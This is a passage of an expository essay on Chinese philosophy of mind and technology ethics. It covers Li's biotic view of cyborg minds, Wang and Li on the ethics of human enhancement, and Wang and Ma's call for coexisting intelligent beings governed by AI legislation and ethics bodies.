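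On the biotic view, a cyborg can have a mind because it has a living body, but it is hard to say how much of that body could be replaced before the mind was lost. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons with chips one at a time while she went on talking normally, Li would have to say that her mind faded or disappeared at some point, even though she never reported a change. He could instead say that her mind lasts as long as the rest of her body is alive, but that would concede a lot to functionalism, because a brain made of chips could then support a mind.

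Li does not treat any of the three societies as inevitable. According to Liu and colleagues, he thinks the outcome depends on the uncertainties of evolution and on human technological culture, including the ethical choices people make about what they value in technology. In *The Technology Spectrum and Ethical Issues of Human Enhancement*, Wang and Li (2024) discuss some of those choices, asking who owns an altered body, whether access to enhancement would be fair, and whether the human species would continue. They want humans and technology to evolve together in balance.

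Wang and Ma want a different kind of balance. They would drop the assumption that AI must only obey people, and they hope for a society in which several kinds of intelligent being live together and benefit one another. Li has little reason to want this if the machines are not alive, because they could not benefit from it. Wang and Ma are more specific than Li about how people might exercise their choice, calling for legislation on AI, independent ethics committees modelled on those in medicine, and a global body for the ethics of technology.
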